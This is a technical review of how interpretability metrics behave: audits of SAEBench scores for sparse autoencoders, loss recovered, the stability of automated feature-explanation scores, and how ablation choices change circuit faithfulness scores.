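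Sparse probing did best on the synthetic SAEs, but it doesn't test the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real SAE, so that each latent wrote the wrong direction back into the model, the sparse probing score only fell from 0.858 to 0.857. Sae-probes and automated interpretation also failed to detect the change. RAVEL's score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and the SCR and TPP scores fell to about zero. If SCR and TPP are dropped, as Chanin recommends, RAVEL will be the only audited evaluation left that would detect a broken decoder, and its current version works only with Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction error should also detect a broken decoder, but it doesn't test whether the SAE separates concepts.

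Even an SAE with random weights scores high on sparse probing. When adjusted to have the same number of active latents as the trained SAE, it scored 0.744, only 0.114 below the trained SAE's 0.858.

### Whether the scores agree on a ranking

Chanin ranked four SAEs by each metric and calculated the rank correlation between each pair of metrics. The average correlation was 0.44 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs described above. He repeated this with four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested dictionaries they trained at each step, and the average fell to 0.08. The metrics therefore agree somewhat when the SAEs are very different, but hardly at all on the small changes researchers usually want to evaluate.

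The most striking disagreement in the second set is between two versions of one metric, sparse probing with one latent and with ten, which had a rank correlation of −0.4. They ranked four of the six pairs of SAEs in opposite orders. But 9 of the 24 possible orderings of four SAEs give a correlation of −0.4 or lower, so this result would be unsurprising for two unrelated rankings. The number of latents, $k$, can also change what the metric tests, since one latent tests whether a concept has a latent of its own and ten test whether a small group captures it.

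Noise is probably the main cause. Chanin trained each of the four Matryoshka variants from three seeds and calculated how much of each score's variance came from the variant, the training seed and the point in training. For sparse probing with one latent, the variant accounted for 5% and the training seed for 71%. The variant accounted for more than 20%, his threshold for a reliable score, in only seven of 34 scores. Four of these measure reconstruction or the share of latents in use, and the other three are overall RAVEL and sae-probes at $k=1$ and $k=5$.

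Nine of the 34 scores had a different winner for each training seed, fewer than the roughly 13 (37.5%) expected if winners were chosen at random. But the nine include SCR and TPP with 10 latents, so the winner on either score in one run might well not win in another.

### Five datasets or 113

Sae-probes is the most reliable probing metric in the audit. It uses 113 datasets, compared with five in ordinary sparse probing, and chooses the strength of the probe's regularisation by cross-validation, which tries several strengths on held-out parts of the training data. Chanin credits both changes for this reliability but doesn't test them separately.

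The original five datasets already supply 35 tasks, so the larger library, with 113, has only about three times as many. If noise were independent between tasks, this increase would reduce the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{113/35}$, or 1.8. If tasks from the same dataset shared all their noise, the factor would be $\sqrt{113/5}$, or 4.8. The standard deviation at $k=1$ fell about ninefold on the 65,000-latent SAE, so the extra data probably isn't the whole explanation. On an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, however, it stayed at 0.003.

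Running the 113 datasets with fixed regularisation, and the original 35 tasks with cross-validation, would separate the effect of the datasets from that of cross-validation. For now, the safest conclusion is that the two changes together reduce reseed noise on most SAEs and distinguish somewhat better between designs. In the first set of four SAEs, the differences between average scores were 5.4 to 6.6 times the jitter between checkpoints for sae-probes, 4.2 times for ordinary sparse probing at $k=1$, and 14.2 times for reconstruction error.

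Changing the library also changes the ranking. Chanin reports reseeded scores for four public SAEs in separate tables. Together, they give this comparison at $k=1$:

| SAE | Sparse probing | sae-probes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 latents | 0.782 | 0.742 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 latents | 0.756 | 0.763 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents | 0.722 | 0.763 |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | 0.700 | 0.690 |

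The Llama SAE ranks first with the original library and third with the larger one, sae-probes. The smaller Gemma SAE beats the larger Gemma SAE by 0.034 with the original library and ties with it in sae-probes. These scores are averages of five runs, and the gaps that change are too large to be reseed noise. Comparing the Llama SAE with the Gemma SAEs involves different language models, which the benchmark isn't designed to rank. But the two Gemma SAEs use activations from the same layer of the same model, so whether the smaller dictionary is better for sparse probing depends on which library a researcher runs.

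### What remains of the Matryoshka result

The other SAEBench authors don't appear to have replied publicly to the audit. Their paper had already acknowledged that sparse probing separates designs poorly and that some metrics are noisy because there are few labelled concepts. It had also warned against using TPP to compare SAEs from different language models, after SAEs trained on a network with random weights scored higher than SAEs trained on the real one.

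Matryoshka's lead on SCR is too large to be reseed noise. *SAEBench* reports margins of 30–40% for hierarchical designs on SCR and absorption. The audited SAE scores about 0.26 on SCR with 20 latents, so a 30% lead would be about 0.08, well above the smallest reliable difference of 0.031. But a higher SCR score may not mean a better SAE. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that Matryoshka still leads on RAVEL, which passed the audit, and on absorption, which Chanin didn't test. The case for Matryoshka is therefore weaker than it was but still reasonable.

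Some evidence also supports SCR. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.46 across 246 SAEs between SCR and a combination of reconstruction and automated interpretation scores. But the reconstruction and interpretation scores are also proxies for quality, and all three scores may depend on sparsity.

Researchers still report SCR and TPP, for example in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026). *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives both for SAEs trained on different amounts and selections of data. In one comparison of four SAEs, TPP with 20 latents ranges from 0.210 to 0.260. That spread is smaller than the threshold of 0.063 from Chanin's audited SAE, so the order of the four on TPP could easily be noise. Their sparse probing scores, from 0.697 to 0.710, are also too close to rank.

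### Loss recovered

SAEBench also measures how well a language model works when an SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. The usual score is loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

- $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to the correct next token.
- $H^*$ is its loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activations.
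- $H_0$ is its loss with zeros in place of the activations.

An SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and one that reconstructs its input perfectly scores 100% (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*).

Setting a layer's activations to zero usually ruins the model's predictions, so the resulting loss, $H_0$, is very high and almost any SAE looks good by comparison. Suppose the ordinary loss is 2.5 and $H_0$ is 12. The table compares this reference with a milder one that gives a loss of 4.

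| Loss with the SAE | Extra loss | Loss recovered, $H_0 = 12$ | Loss recovered, $H_0 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.1 | 98.9% | 93% |
| 2.8 | 0.3 | 96.8% | 80% |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 94.7% | 67% |

The last SAE does five times as much damage as the first, but with zeros as the reference it scores only four points lower. An extra loss of 0.5 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by 39%, so small differences in score near 100% can matter. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, training one SAE on five times as much randomly selected data raised its loss recovered only from 0.945 to 0.961, but this removed 29% of the remaining damage.

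Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) object in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that even a very poor explanation of the model's behaviour can score highly on this scale. They suggest measuring how much computation it would take to train a language model to the same loss. Their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, but the resulting loss was equivalent to that expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. The computation measure is much easier to interpret, but it requires knowing how the model's loss falls with training computation, which outsiders rarely know for commercial models. Zero ablation is still used, for instance in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

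All SAEs on the same layer of the same model share the same $H_0$, so it can't change how this score ranks them, but it can change the ranking across layers or models. Suppose replacing activations with zeros raises the loss to 12 at one layer and to 6 at another. An SAE that adds 0.3 to the loss at the first layer scores 96.8%, while an SAE that adds only 0.2 at the second scores 94.3%.

Karvonen and colleagues found such a reversal when they compared SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on a copy with random weights. They used a similar score, based on the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. The SAEs for the trained model changed its predictions more but got higher normalised scores, because zeroing the activations changes the trained model's predictions far more than the random copy's.

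Random dictionaries can also serve as the reference. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* uses them to measure a different property, whether SAEs trained from different seeds learn the same directions. With limited training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between seeds was still within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries.

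Ranking SAEs by reconstruction can put the wrong one first, whatever reference value is used to scale the score. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes a toy model with known features in which SAEs were limited to fewer active latents than there were active features. The trained SAEs mixed correlated features together and reconstructed the activations better than an SAE built from the true features.

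## Automated scores for feature explanations

SAEBench's automated interpretation score barely changed when Chanin reran it with different random seeds, but the score is an average over many latents. People who use an SAE often need explanations of particular latents, and a single latent's score is much less stable than the average.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this kind of scoring at OpenAI for neurons, the individual units of a network. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, scaled it up to SAE latents, which most researchers call features. The procedure has four steps:

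1. Run the model and the SAE over a large collection of text, and record where each latent activates.
2. Pick some texts on which the latent activates.
3. Show them to a language model, the explainer, and ask what they have in common.
4. Give the explanation to another language model, the scorer, and measure how well it predicts the latent's activity on a set of texts.

Choices at each step can affect the score. The text collection determines which latents researchers can study. About 30% of the latents in one large SAE activated no more than 200 times on 10 million tokens of web text, compared with 15% on text closer to the SAE's training data. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based on the examples that activate a latent most strongly tend to be precise but miss its weaker uses, while explanations based on examples spread evenly over all activation strengths can be too broad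 to be useful. The explainer model and the wording of the explanation can also affect the score.

### Four ways to score an explanation

- Simulation: the scorer predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 0 is chance.
- Detection: the scorer says which whole texts activate the latent. The score is an AUC, so 0.5 is chance.
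- Fuzzing: the scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The score is again an AUC or an accuracy.
- Purity: the scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the concept, and researchers drop the ambiguous texts. They then sort the rest by the latent's activation. The score is the average precision, which is 1 if every text that expresses the concept ranks above every text that doesn't.

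These scores can legitimately differ for the same explanation. An explanation that names the right token but ignores its context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, warns that simulation favours broad explanations. If a latent activates on "stop" only in some contexts, a simulator that predicts activation wherever the word appears can still achieve a high correlation.

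### Changing one choice at a time

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much each choice matters. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active latents per experiment. Gemini Flash scored every explanation. In their standard set-up it also wrote the explanations, from the ten passages in the Pile (a large mixed collection of text) that activated the latent most strongly. They then varied:

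- the corpus: the Pile, C4 (web text), Wikipedia or computer code, with a new explanation for each;
- the draw: five random selections of ten passages from the latent's 100 strongest;
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini;
- the wording: the original explanation and three paraphrases.

To find out whether latents keep their scores, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

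Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to stable differences between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one latent's score across conditions. An ICC of 1 means that each latent's score is the same in every condition. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| Choice varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
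|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection is the most stable score overall, but it is stable only under changes to the explainer or the wording. All four scores are unreliable when the examples or the corpus change. Fuzzing is the least affected by new examples, but it is the only score that paraphrasing alone makes unreliable. Fuzzing averages are between about 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance, so the score may have little difference between latents to measure.

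An estimated ICC can be negative, even though the ratio of variances it estimates can't, if a latent's scores vary so much between draws that they swamp any differences between latents. The negative values for simulation therefore don't mean that redrawing tends to reverse the order of the latents. The ICC also treats a shift shared by all latents as error, so if every score rises by 0.3, the order stays the same but the ICC falls. Such shifts were large here. On Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, removing the shared shifts would raise the ICC to roughly 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, which means that noise still keeps latents from holding much of their order between draws.

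The same draws gave the highest and lowest average simulation scores on both models, which would be surprising if the draws were independent. One possible cause is a shared random seed that picked the same positions from every latent's list of 100 passages.

The simulation result may also depend on an unusual prompt. The paper describes predictions for each token, but the prompt it prints calls for one number per text. Within a draw, the scores of different latents had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35. Correlations between unrelated numbers have a similar spread, with a standard deviation of 0.33 over 10 texts and 0.23 over 20. If van der Ben and colleagues did use one number per text, token-level simulation could be considerably more stable than their results suggest.

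### How averages hide a changing order

If three latents score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on one corpus and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on another, the average is 0.7 on both, but the order is reversed. Purity on Pythia showed a similar pattern. Its average was 0.628 on the Pile, 0.628 on C4, 0.623 on Wikipedia and 0.621 on code, but the ICC was only 0.12.

Averages are often all that a comparison of SAEs needs. *ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, compares methods by the average rubric score that GPT-4o gives to 100 random latents from each. Anyone who picks out the best-explained latents for closer study needs a stable order as well. van der Ben and colleagues test this with the Jaccard overlap between the $k$ highest-scoring latents in two conditions, $A$ and $B$:

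$$J_k = \frac{|T_k^A \cap T_k^B|}{|T_k^A \cup T_k^B|}, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{J_k}{k/(2N-k)}$$

$T_k^A$ is the set of the top $k$ latents in condition $A$, and $N$ is the total number of latents. The lift is the overlap between two lists divided by roughly the overlap expected from two random lists, so a lift of 1 means the lists overlap about as much as they would by chance. With 267 latents and $k=10$, identical lists have a lift of 52.4.

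When the wording changed, the lift for detection on Pythia was 42.9, which means the two lists shared nine of their ten latents. When the draw changed, the lift for simulation was 0.82, or about one shared latent for every three pairs of lists, slightly fewer than random lists would share.

Checking that the explanations stay similar doesn't catch this problem. For one Pythia latent, all five draws produced almost the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

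Detection has a different weakness as a way to choose latents, which is that its scores are coarse. With ten activating and ten other texts, and a yes or no answer for each, the score can only change in steps of 0.05. The standard deviation across latents within each draw was also about 0.05, so many latents tie and the top ten can depend on how the software breaks ties.

### Why a new corpus may change the order for good reason

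A latent that responds to comments in assembly code should be easier to explain on code than on Wikipedia, so a change of corpus can reveal a real specialisation. Of 258 Pythia latents that activated on the Pile sample, only 190 activated on all four corpora. Some latents also respond to the same concept in different settings. The explanation for one latent was about bacteria and infection on the Pile and about computer viruses on code, and its simulation scores were fairly high on both (0.87 and 0.79).

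van der Ben and colleagues argue that specialisation can't explain everything, because scores also disagree between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. They cite a top-ten lift of 0.68 for this pair on both models. But their detailed results give 0.68 as the Pythia figure for all corpora together, and 0.97 for Apertus, so the evidence on the pair itself is unclear. A better argument is that changing the corpus also changes the example passages, and changing the passages within one corpus is already enough to scramble the order. Several draws from each corpus would show how much of the disagreement is left for specialisation to explain.

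### Pipeline choices compared with SAE design

van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs with the pipeline fixed. They conclude that the pipeline accounts for much more of the variance in scores than the design does. These are their percentages for Pythia:

| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
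| Fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

On Apertus, the design's share reaches 15% for detection and is at most 3% for the other scores.

These percentages probably exaggerate the problem for comparisons between SAEs. Average detection scores on Pythia varied by 0.033 across corpora and 0.021 across designs, which are much closer than the shares of 60% and 1% would suggest. The pipeline shares presumably include variation in individual latents' scores, which largely cancels in an average over 250 latents. The design share can't include this variation, because a latent in one SAE has no counterpart in another. Average simulation scores varied slightly more across designs (0.60 to 0.76) than across corpora (0.57 to 0.71).

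Redrawing the examples still changed average simulation and purity scores much more than changing the design did, so it is unsafe to compare such scores between papers that used different pipelines. Comparing within one pipeline is safer because part of the shift will affect both SAEs, but van der Ben and colleagues didn't test whether the designs would keep the same order after a redraw.

The order of the designs does depend on which score researchers use:

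| SAE on Pythia | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.756 | 0.658 | 0.545 | 0.633 |
| BatchTopK | 0.682 | 0.657 | 0.554 | 0.613 |
| Matryoshka | 0.602 | 0.678 | 0.546 | 0.622 |

On Pythia, Matryoshka comes last on simulation and first on detection. Most of the other gaps on Pythia are too small to mean much. On Apertus, BatchTopK comes last on simulation (0.508) and first on detection (0.700).

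### Scoring without the explanation

A stable score could still measure the wrong thing. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) checked whether the way pipelines build their test items gives clues to the right answer. The data included 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 random latents of GPT-2 small, taken from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of latents.

Neuronpedia cuts each activating example to 17 tokens around the latent's strongest activation, so the peak is on the centre token in 91% of them. The marks therefore nearly always include the centre token in activating examples and rarely do in non-activating ones. Chen tested a rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token has a mark. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating examples) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the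 explanations.

The stored runs don't record the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and inferred the version. If the marks on non-activating examples were instead placed at random, the centre rule would score 0.880, and its advantage would no longer be statistically clear. A rule that only counts marks doesn't depend on where they are, and it scored 0.969. It works because non-activating examples have 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for activating ones.

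The clues vary between pipelines. The current version of EleutherAI's software no longer centres its examples by default. However, it always marks the same position in non-activating examples, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978. SAEBench shows its texts without marks, so these rules don't apply to it.

Simulation has a related weakness, because test sets usually mix a latent's strongest texts with random ones. A scorer can get a good correlation by telling these two groups apart, even if it can't tell which token matters. Chen separates the two skills with

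$$r = \eta \, \hat\eta \, r_b + \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)} \; r_w$$

- $r$ is the simulation score.
- $r_w$ is the correlation between predicted and actual activations within texts.
- $r_b$ is the correlation between the texts' average predicted and average actual activations.
- $\eta^2$ and $\hat\eta^2$ are the shares of the actual and predicted variance that lie between texts.

A predictor that assigns each text's true average activation to every token in it scores $\eta$. On 400 neurons from OpenAI's original release, $\eta$ averages 0.288, while GPT-4's published simulations scored 0.160. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest texts first, so a rule that predicts activity on the first five texts scored 0.227. GPT-4's simulations had no access to this order, so it can't have raised their score.

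The formula also helps explain why the ranking of two scorers changes with the correlation used. Chen compared GPT-4 with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev led by 0.197 to 0.160 on the usual correlation, but about three quarters of that lead came from differences between texts. On rank correlation the two nearly tied, with GPT-4 ahead by 0.083 to 0.074.

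### Whether the clues distort rankings

A clue in the data matters less if scorers don't use it. On Neuronpedia, three language models each answered 14 or 15 of 16 items correctly when the centre mark pointed to the wrong answer. Sixteen items are too few to rule out some use of the clue, and Chen couldn't settle whether the models use the number of marks. Scorers trained on such data are a greater concern. A small model trained on Neuronpedia's examples scored 0.526 on new latents, and 0.438 when trained without any explanations.

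To remove the position clue, Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary text so that the peak could fall anywhere. The best rule based on a fixed position then scored 0.015. Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled between latents, so it does use the explanations. An open 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

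Jev's score had been 0.478 on Neuronpedia's examples, though these also differed in length and in their mix of texts. The ranking of the latents changed less than the overall level of their scores. Across 49 latents, the rank correlation between the two sets was 0.73, compared with about 0.9 between two halves of the same set. Chen's planned test did not show that the position clue reorders latents, but it used only one scorer and one SAE.

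Chen recommends publishing the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation alongside every explanation score. This score serves as a floor, as text-only classifiers do for language model probes. On Neuronpedia, it raises the floor from 0.5 to 0.979, above the language models' scores. A score of 0.838 is therefore no evidence that the models used the explanations, though it doesn't prove that they ignored them. Chen would count a score as evidence only if it beats this floor and falls to the floor or below when the explanations are shuffled. For fuzzing, giving non-activating examples the same pattern of marks as activating ones should bring the floor back to 0.5, but Chen hasn't yet built such a test set.

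## Faithfulness scores for circuits

Researchers look for circuits to learn how the parts of a model work together, which an explanation of a single latent or neuron doesn't show. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads (which move information between tokens) and MLP blocks (which process each token separately). An edge connects two components if one reads the other's output. A circuit is a small part of this graph that produces one behaviour, and its faithfulness score measures how well that part alone reproduces the full model's behaviour.

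### From a circuit to a percentage

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit. Wang and colleagues examined how the language model GPT-2 small fills in the name of a person who receives something. If a prompt mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", the answer is Mary, the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). They measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the other name. The full model averaged 3.56. Their circuit of 26 attention heads came within 0.46 of that, reaching 87% of the full model's performance.

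To run a circuit alone, researchers have to ablate everything outside it, and they can do this in several ways:

- **Zero ablation** sets the outside activations to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant.
- **Mean ablation** replaces each outside activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. Wang and colleagues used the same sentences with three unrelated names, so the average keeps the grammar but loses the information about which name is repeated.
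- **Resample ablation** takes the activation from one corrupted prompt, such as one of these three-name sentences.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the usual normalised score:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average performance, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. The fully ablated model's performance is the floor and the full model's is the ceiling, as in the loss recovered score for SAEs. Wang and colleagues' 87% comes from the same formula with the floor set to zero.

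The table shows the effect of changing only the floor. The full model's logit difference is 3.56 throughout. The circuit with a logit difference of 3.10 is from Wang and colleagues, and the other two are invented.

| Circuit's logit difference | Floor 0 | Floor −3.56 | Floor 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.10 | 87% | 94% | 82% |
| 4.20 | 118% | 109% | 125% |
| −0.50 | −14% | 43% | −59% |

A floor of 0 means that the fully ablated model favours neither name. The floor would be about −3.56 if the corrupted prompts swapped the roles of the two names, because the fully ablated model would then give the corrupted prompt's answer. A floor of 1.00 means that the ablation leaves some information about the answer.

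A circuit can score above 100% if it favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. This can happen in GPT-2 small when the circuit omits attention heads that reduce the model's preference for that name. A circuit that keeps those heads but omits the ones that promote the right name can do worse than the fully ablated model, which gives a negative score. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports negative scores instead of setting them to zero, because the sign is informative.

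The order of the three circuits is the same in every column because they share a floor and a ceiling. But in a real experiment, changing the ablation also changes the activations that the circuit receives from the rest of the model. This changes $m(C)$, so the order can change too.

### One circuit under many ablations

Zhang and Nanda compared some of these choices, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) later examined a larger set. It lists six: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes or edges, what value to insert, which token positions to intervene on, whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies it reviews made the same six choices.

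They then retested the IOI circuit, changing how they ablated the model and calculated the score:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, though the difference is statistically clear only for nodes |
| Ablate at every token position, not just outside those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | Steadily higher |
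| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The edge result is the hardest to reconcile with the original claim. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its edges and token positions, but tested it by ablating nodes. Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the specified positions, which matches the claim best, and found a median score well over 100%. Some other combinations gave scores below 0%.

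Resampling and the number of reference prompts may affect scores for the same reason. A resampled activation is in effect an average over one prompt, so it carries that prompt's details into the run. Averaging over more prompts removes such details, which could explain why scores rise as the reference set grows.

The order of averaging and dividing matters because the denominator, the full model's logit difference, is small on some prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 6.0 and 0.2, and the circuit's are 4.8 and 0.8. Averaging first gives 2.8/3.1, or 90%. Dividing first gives 80% and 400%, which average 240%. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even with a fixed method, the scores of the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not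 on many individual prompts.

### How the ablation shapes the task

Miller and colleagues argue that some of these differences are more than measurement error, because the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform. Zero ablation removes all the information outside the circuit, including that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to work that out as well as choose between the names. Mean ablation over similar sentences supplies this context, so the circuit only has to choose.

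Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the token positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. An earlier study had tested three discovery algorithms that rely on resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and none of them fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues tested against the resample-ablation circuit instead, and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

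The floor depends on the type of ablation in real models too. One circuit in Pythia-2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When everything is mean-ablated, the model is right about 33% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When everything is resampled, its accuracy is 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport.

A researcher who has decided which question to ask therefore can't treat zero and mean ablation as interchangeable. The choice between node and edge ablation isn't free either, since Miller and colleagues say that researchers should test a circuit specified by edges with edge ablation. The number of reference prompts, however, affects only how precisely researchers estimate the same average, so a conclusion that depends on it is fragile. It is harder to say whether mean and resample ablation are interchangeable. Both remove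 what varies between prompts and keep what is constant, but resampling can also add a signal for a wrong answer.

Faithfulness scores also depend on the ablation method in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, and tests the resulting circuits by resampling. Under mean ablation, its circuits for completing Python documentation score 0.00 on Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 on Llama-3.2-1B. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), circuits validated by mean ablation did much worse in early trials of causal scrubbing, a stricter test based on resampling.

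Changing the ablation can also reorder models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy rises when edges found for only one kind of input are added to a core of edges shared by the circuits for several kinds. With resampling, the gain increases with model size, from 0.12 in Pythia-70M to 0.76 in Pythia-1.4B. With mean ablation, the gain in Pythia-1.4B is only 0.14, less than in the three middle-sized models. However, mean ablation makes the core fail in the three largest models, so their gains start from an accuracy near zero.

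### 15,840 ways to look for one circuit

Miller and colleagues mostly changed how they scored an existing circuit. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, also varied how the circuit is found. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how they work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts with the same model and the same tool would file the same account. The procedure has four steps:

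1. Choose a specification, meaning one combination of settings.
2. Run circuit discovery on GPT-2 small and the IOI task, and use a threshold on an evaluation metric to select a circuit of between 10 and 10,000 edges. The full graph has 32,491.
3. Use fixed code to turn the circuit into a claim. The main version states whether early, middle or late layers dominate, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed, so nine claims are possible.
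4. Compare every pair of specifications. If their claims differ, the pair counts as a flip.

If $n_c$ of $N$ specifications give claim $c$, the flip rate is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

This is the chance that two specifications drawn at random give different claims. With nine equally common claims it would be about 0.89.

Mahale fixed the analysis plan, the claim code and the thresholds for success before the main run, and drafted an abstract for each outcome. The plan had 18,480 specifications. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, so the results come from the remaining 7,561.

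The flip rate was 0.7316, with a 95% interval of 0.725 to 0.738. The interval covers uncertainty within this grid, not across other models or tasks. The table shows the flip rate among pairs that share one setting.

| Setting held fixed | Options planned | Flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 0.594 | 0.138 |
| Ablation | 7 | 0.701 | 0.030 |
| Discovery objective | 7 | 0.702 | 0.030 |
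| Threshold | 3 | 0.707 | 0.025 |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 0.709 | 0.022 |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 0.723 | 0.008 |
| Random seed | 5 | 0.731 | 0.001 |

Fixing the metric has the largest effect of any single setting, a reduction of 0.1377, but more than half of the pairs still flip. This figure mainly describes comprehensiveness, which supplies about 77% of the pairs that share a metric because nearly all of its specifications produced a circuit, compared with 22% to 37% for the other three metrics.

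### How much of the flipping comes from circuit size

The most common claim (41% of specifications) is that the behaviour is in early layers and is distributed. The second most common (28%) is that it is in late layers and is sparse. Mahale calls these claims contradictory, but they also describe circuits of very different sizes. In about two thirds of the specifications that led to the most common claim, the circuit had 10,000 edges, nearly a third of the whole graph.

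Comparing only circuits of the same size lowers the flip rate to 0.2746, a larger reduction than fixing any setting. If the claim also leaves out size and names only the layers, the rate is 0.2706, still above the preset threshold of 0.20. These averages include the circuits with 5,000 and 10,000 edges, which never flip when compared at the same size. Without them, the same-size flip rate is about 0.45. The instability is therefore considerable for small circuits, the ones a person could hope to understand.

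Controlling for size also reverses one of Mahale's comparisons. Across all sizes, the discovered circuits have a higher flip rate than random edge sets of matching sizes (0.732 against 0.677), but within sizes they have a lower one (0.275 against 0.423). Large random sets touch every component and so always give the same claim, which lowers the overall rate for random sets. Mahale reports both comparisons and rightly relies on the one within sizes.

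### Whether the alternatives were equivalent

Mahale counted a setting as defensible if it came from a published implementation. This prevents anyone from inventing odd settings to raise the flip rate, but it doesn't show that the settings can be used to answer the same question. The seven ablations can define different tasks, as Miller and colleagues argue. The metrics also differ in purpose, since sufficiency normally tests whether the circuit works alone, while comprehensiveness tests whether removing it harms the model. By Del Giudice and Gangestad's standard, many of these options are non-equivalent or uncertain, so 0.7316 is better read as the disagreement across published practice than among analysts who have agreed on a question. The figure of 0.594 is closer to the disagreement among such analysts, although it still mixes ablations.

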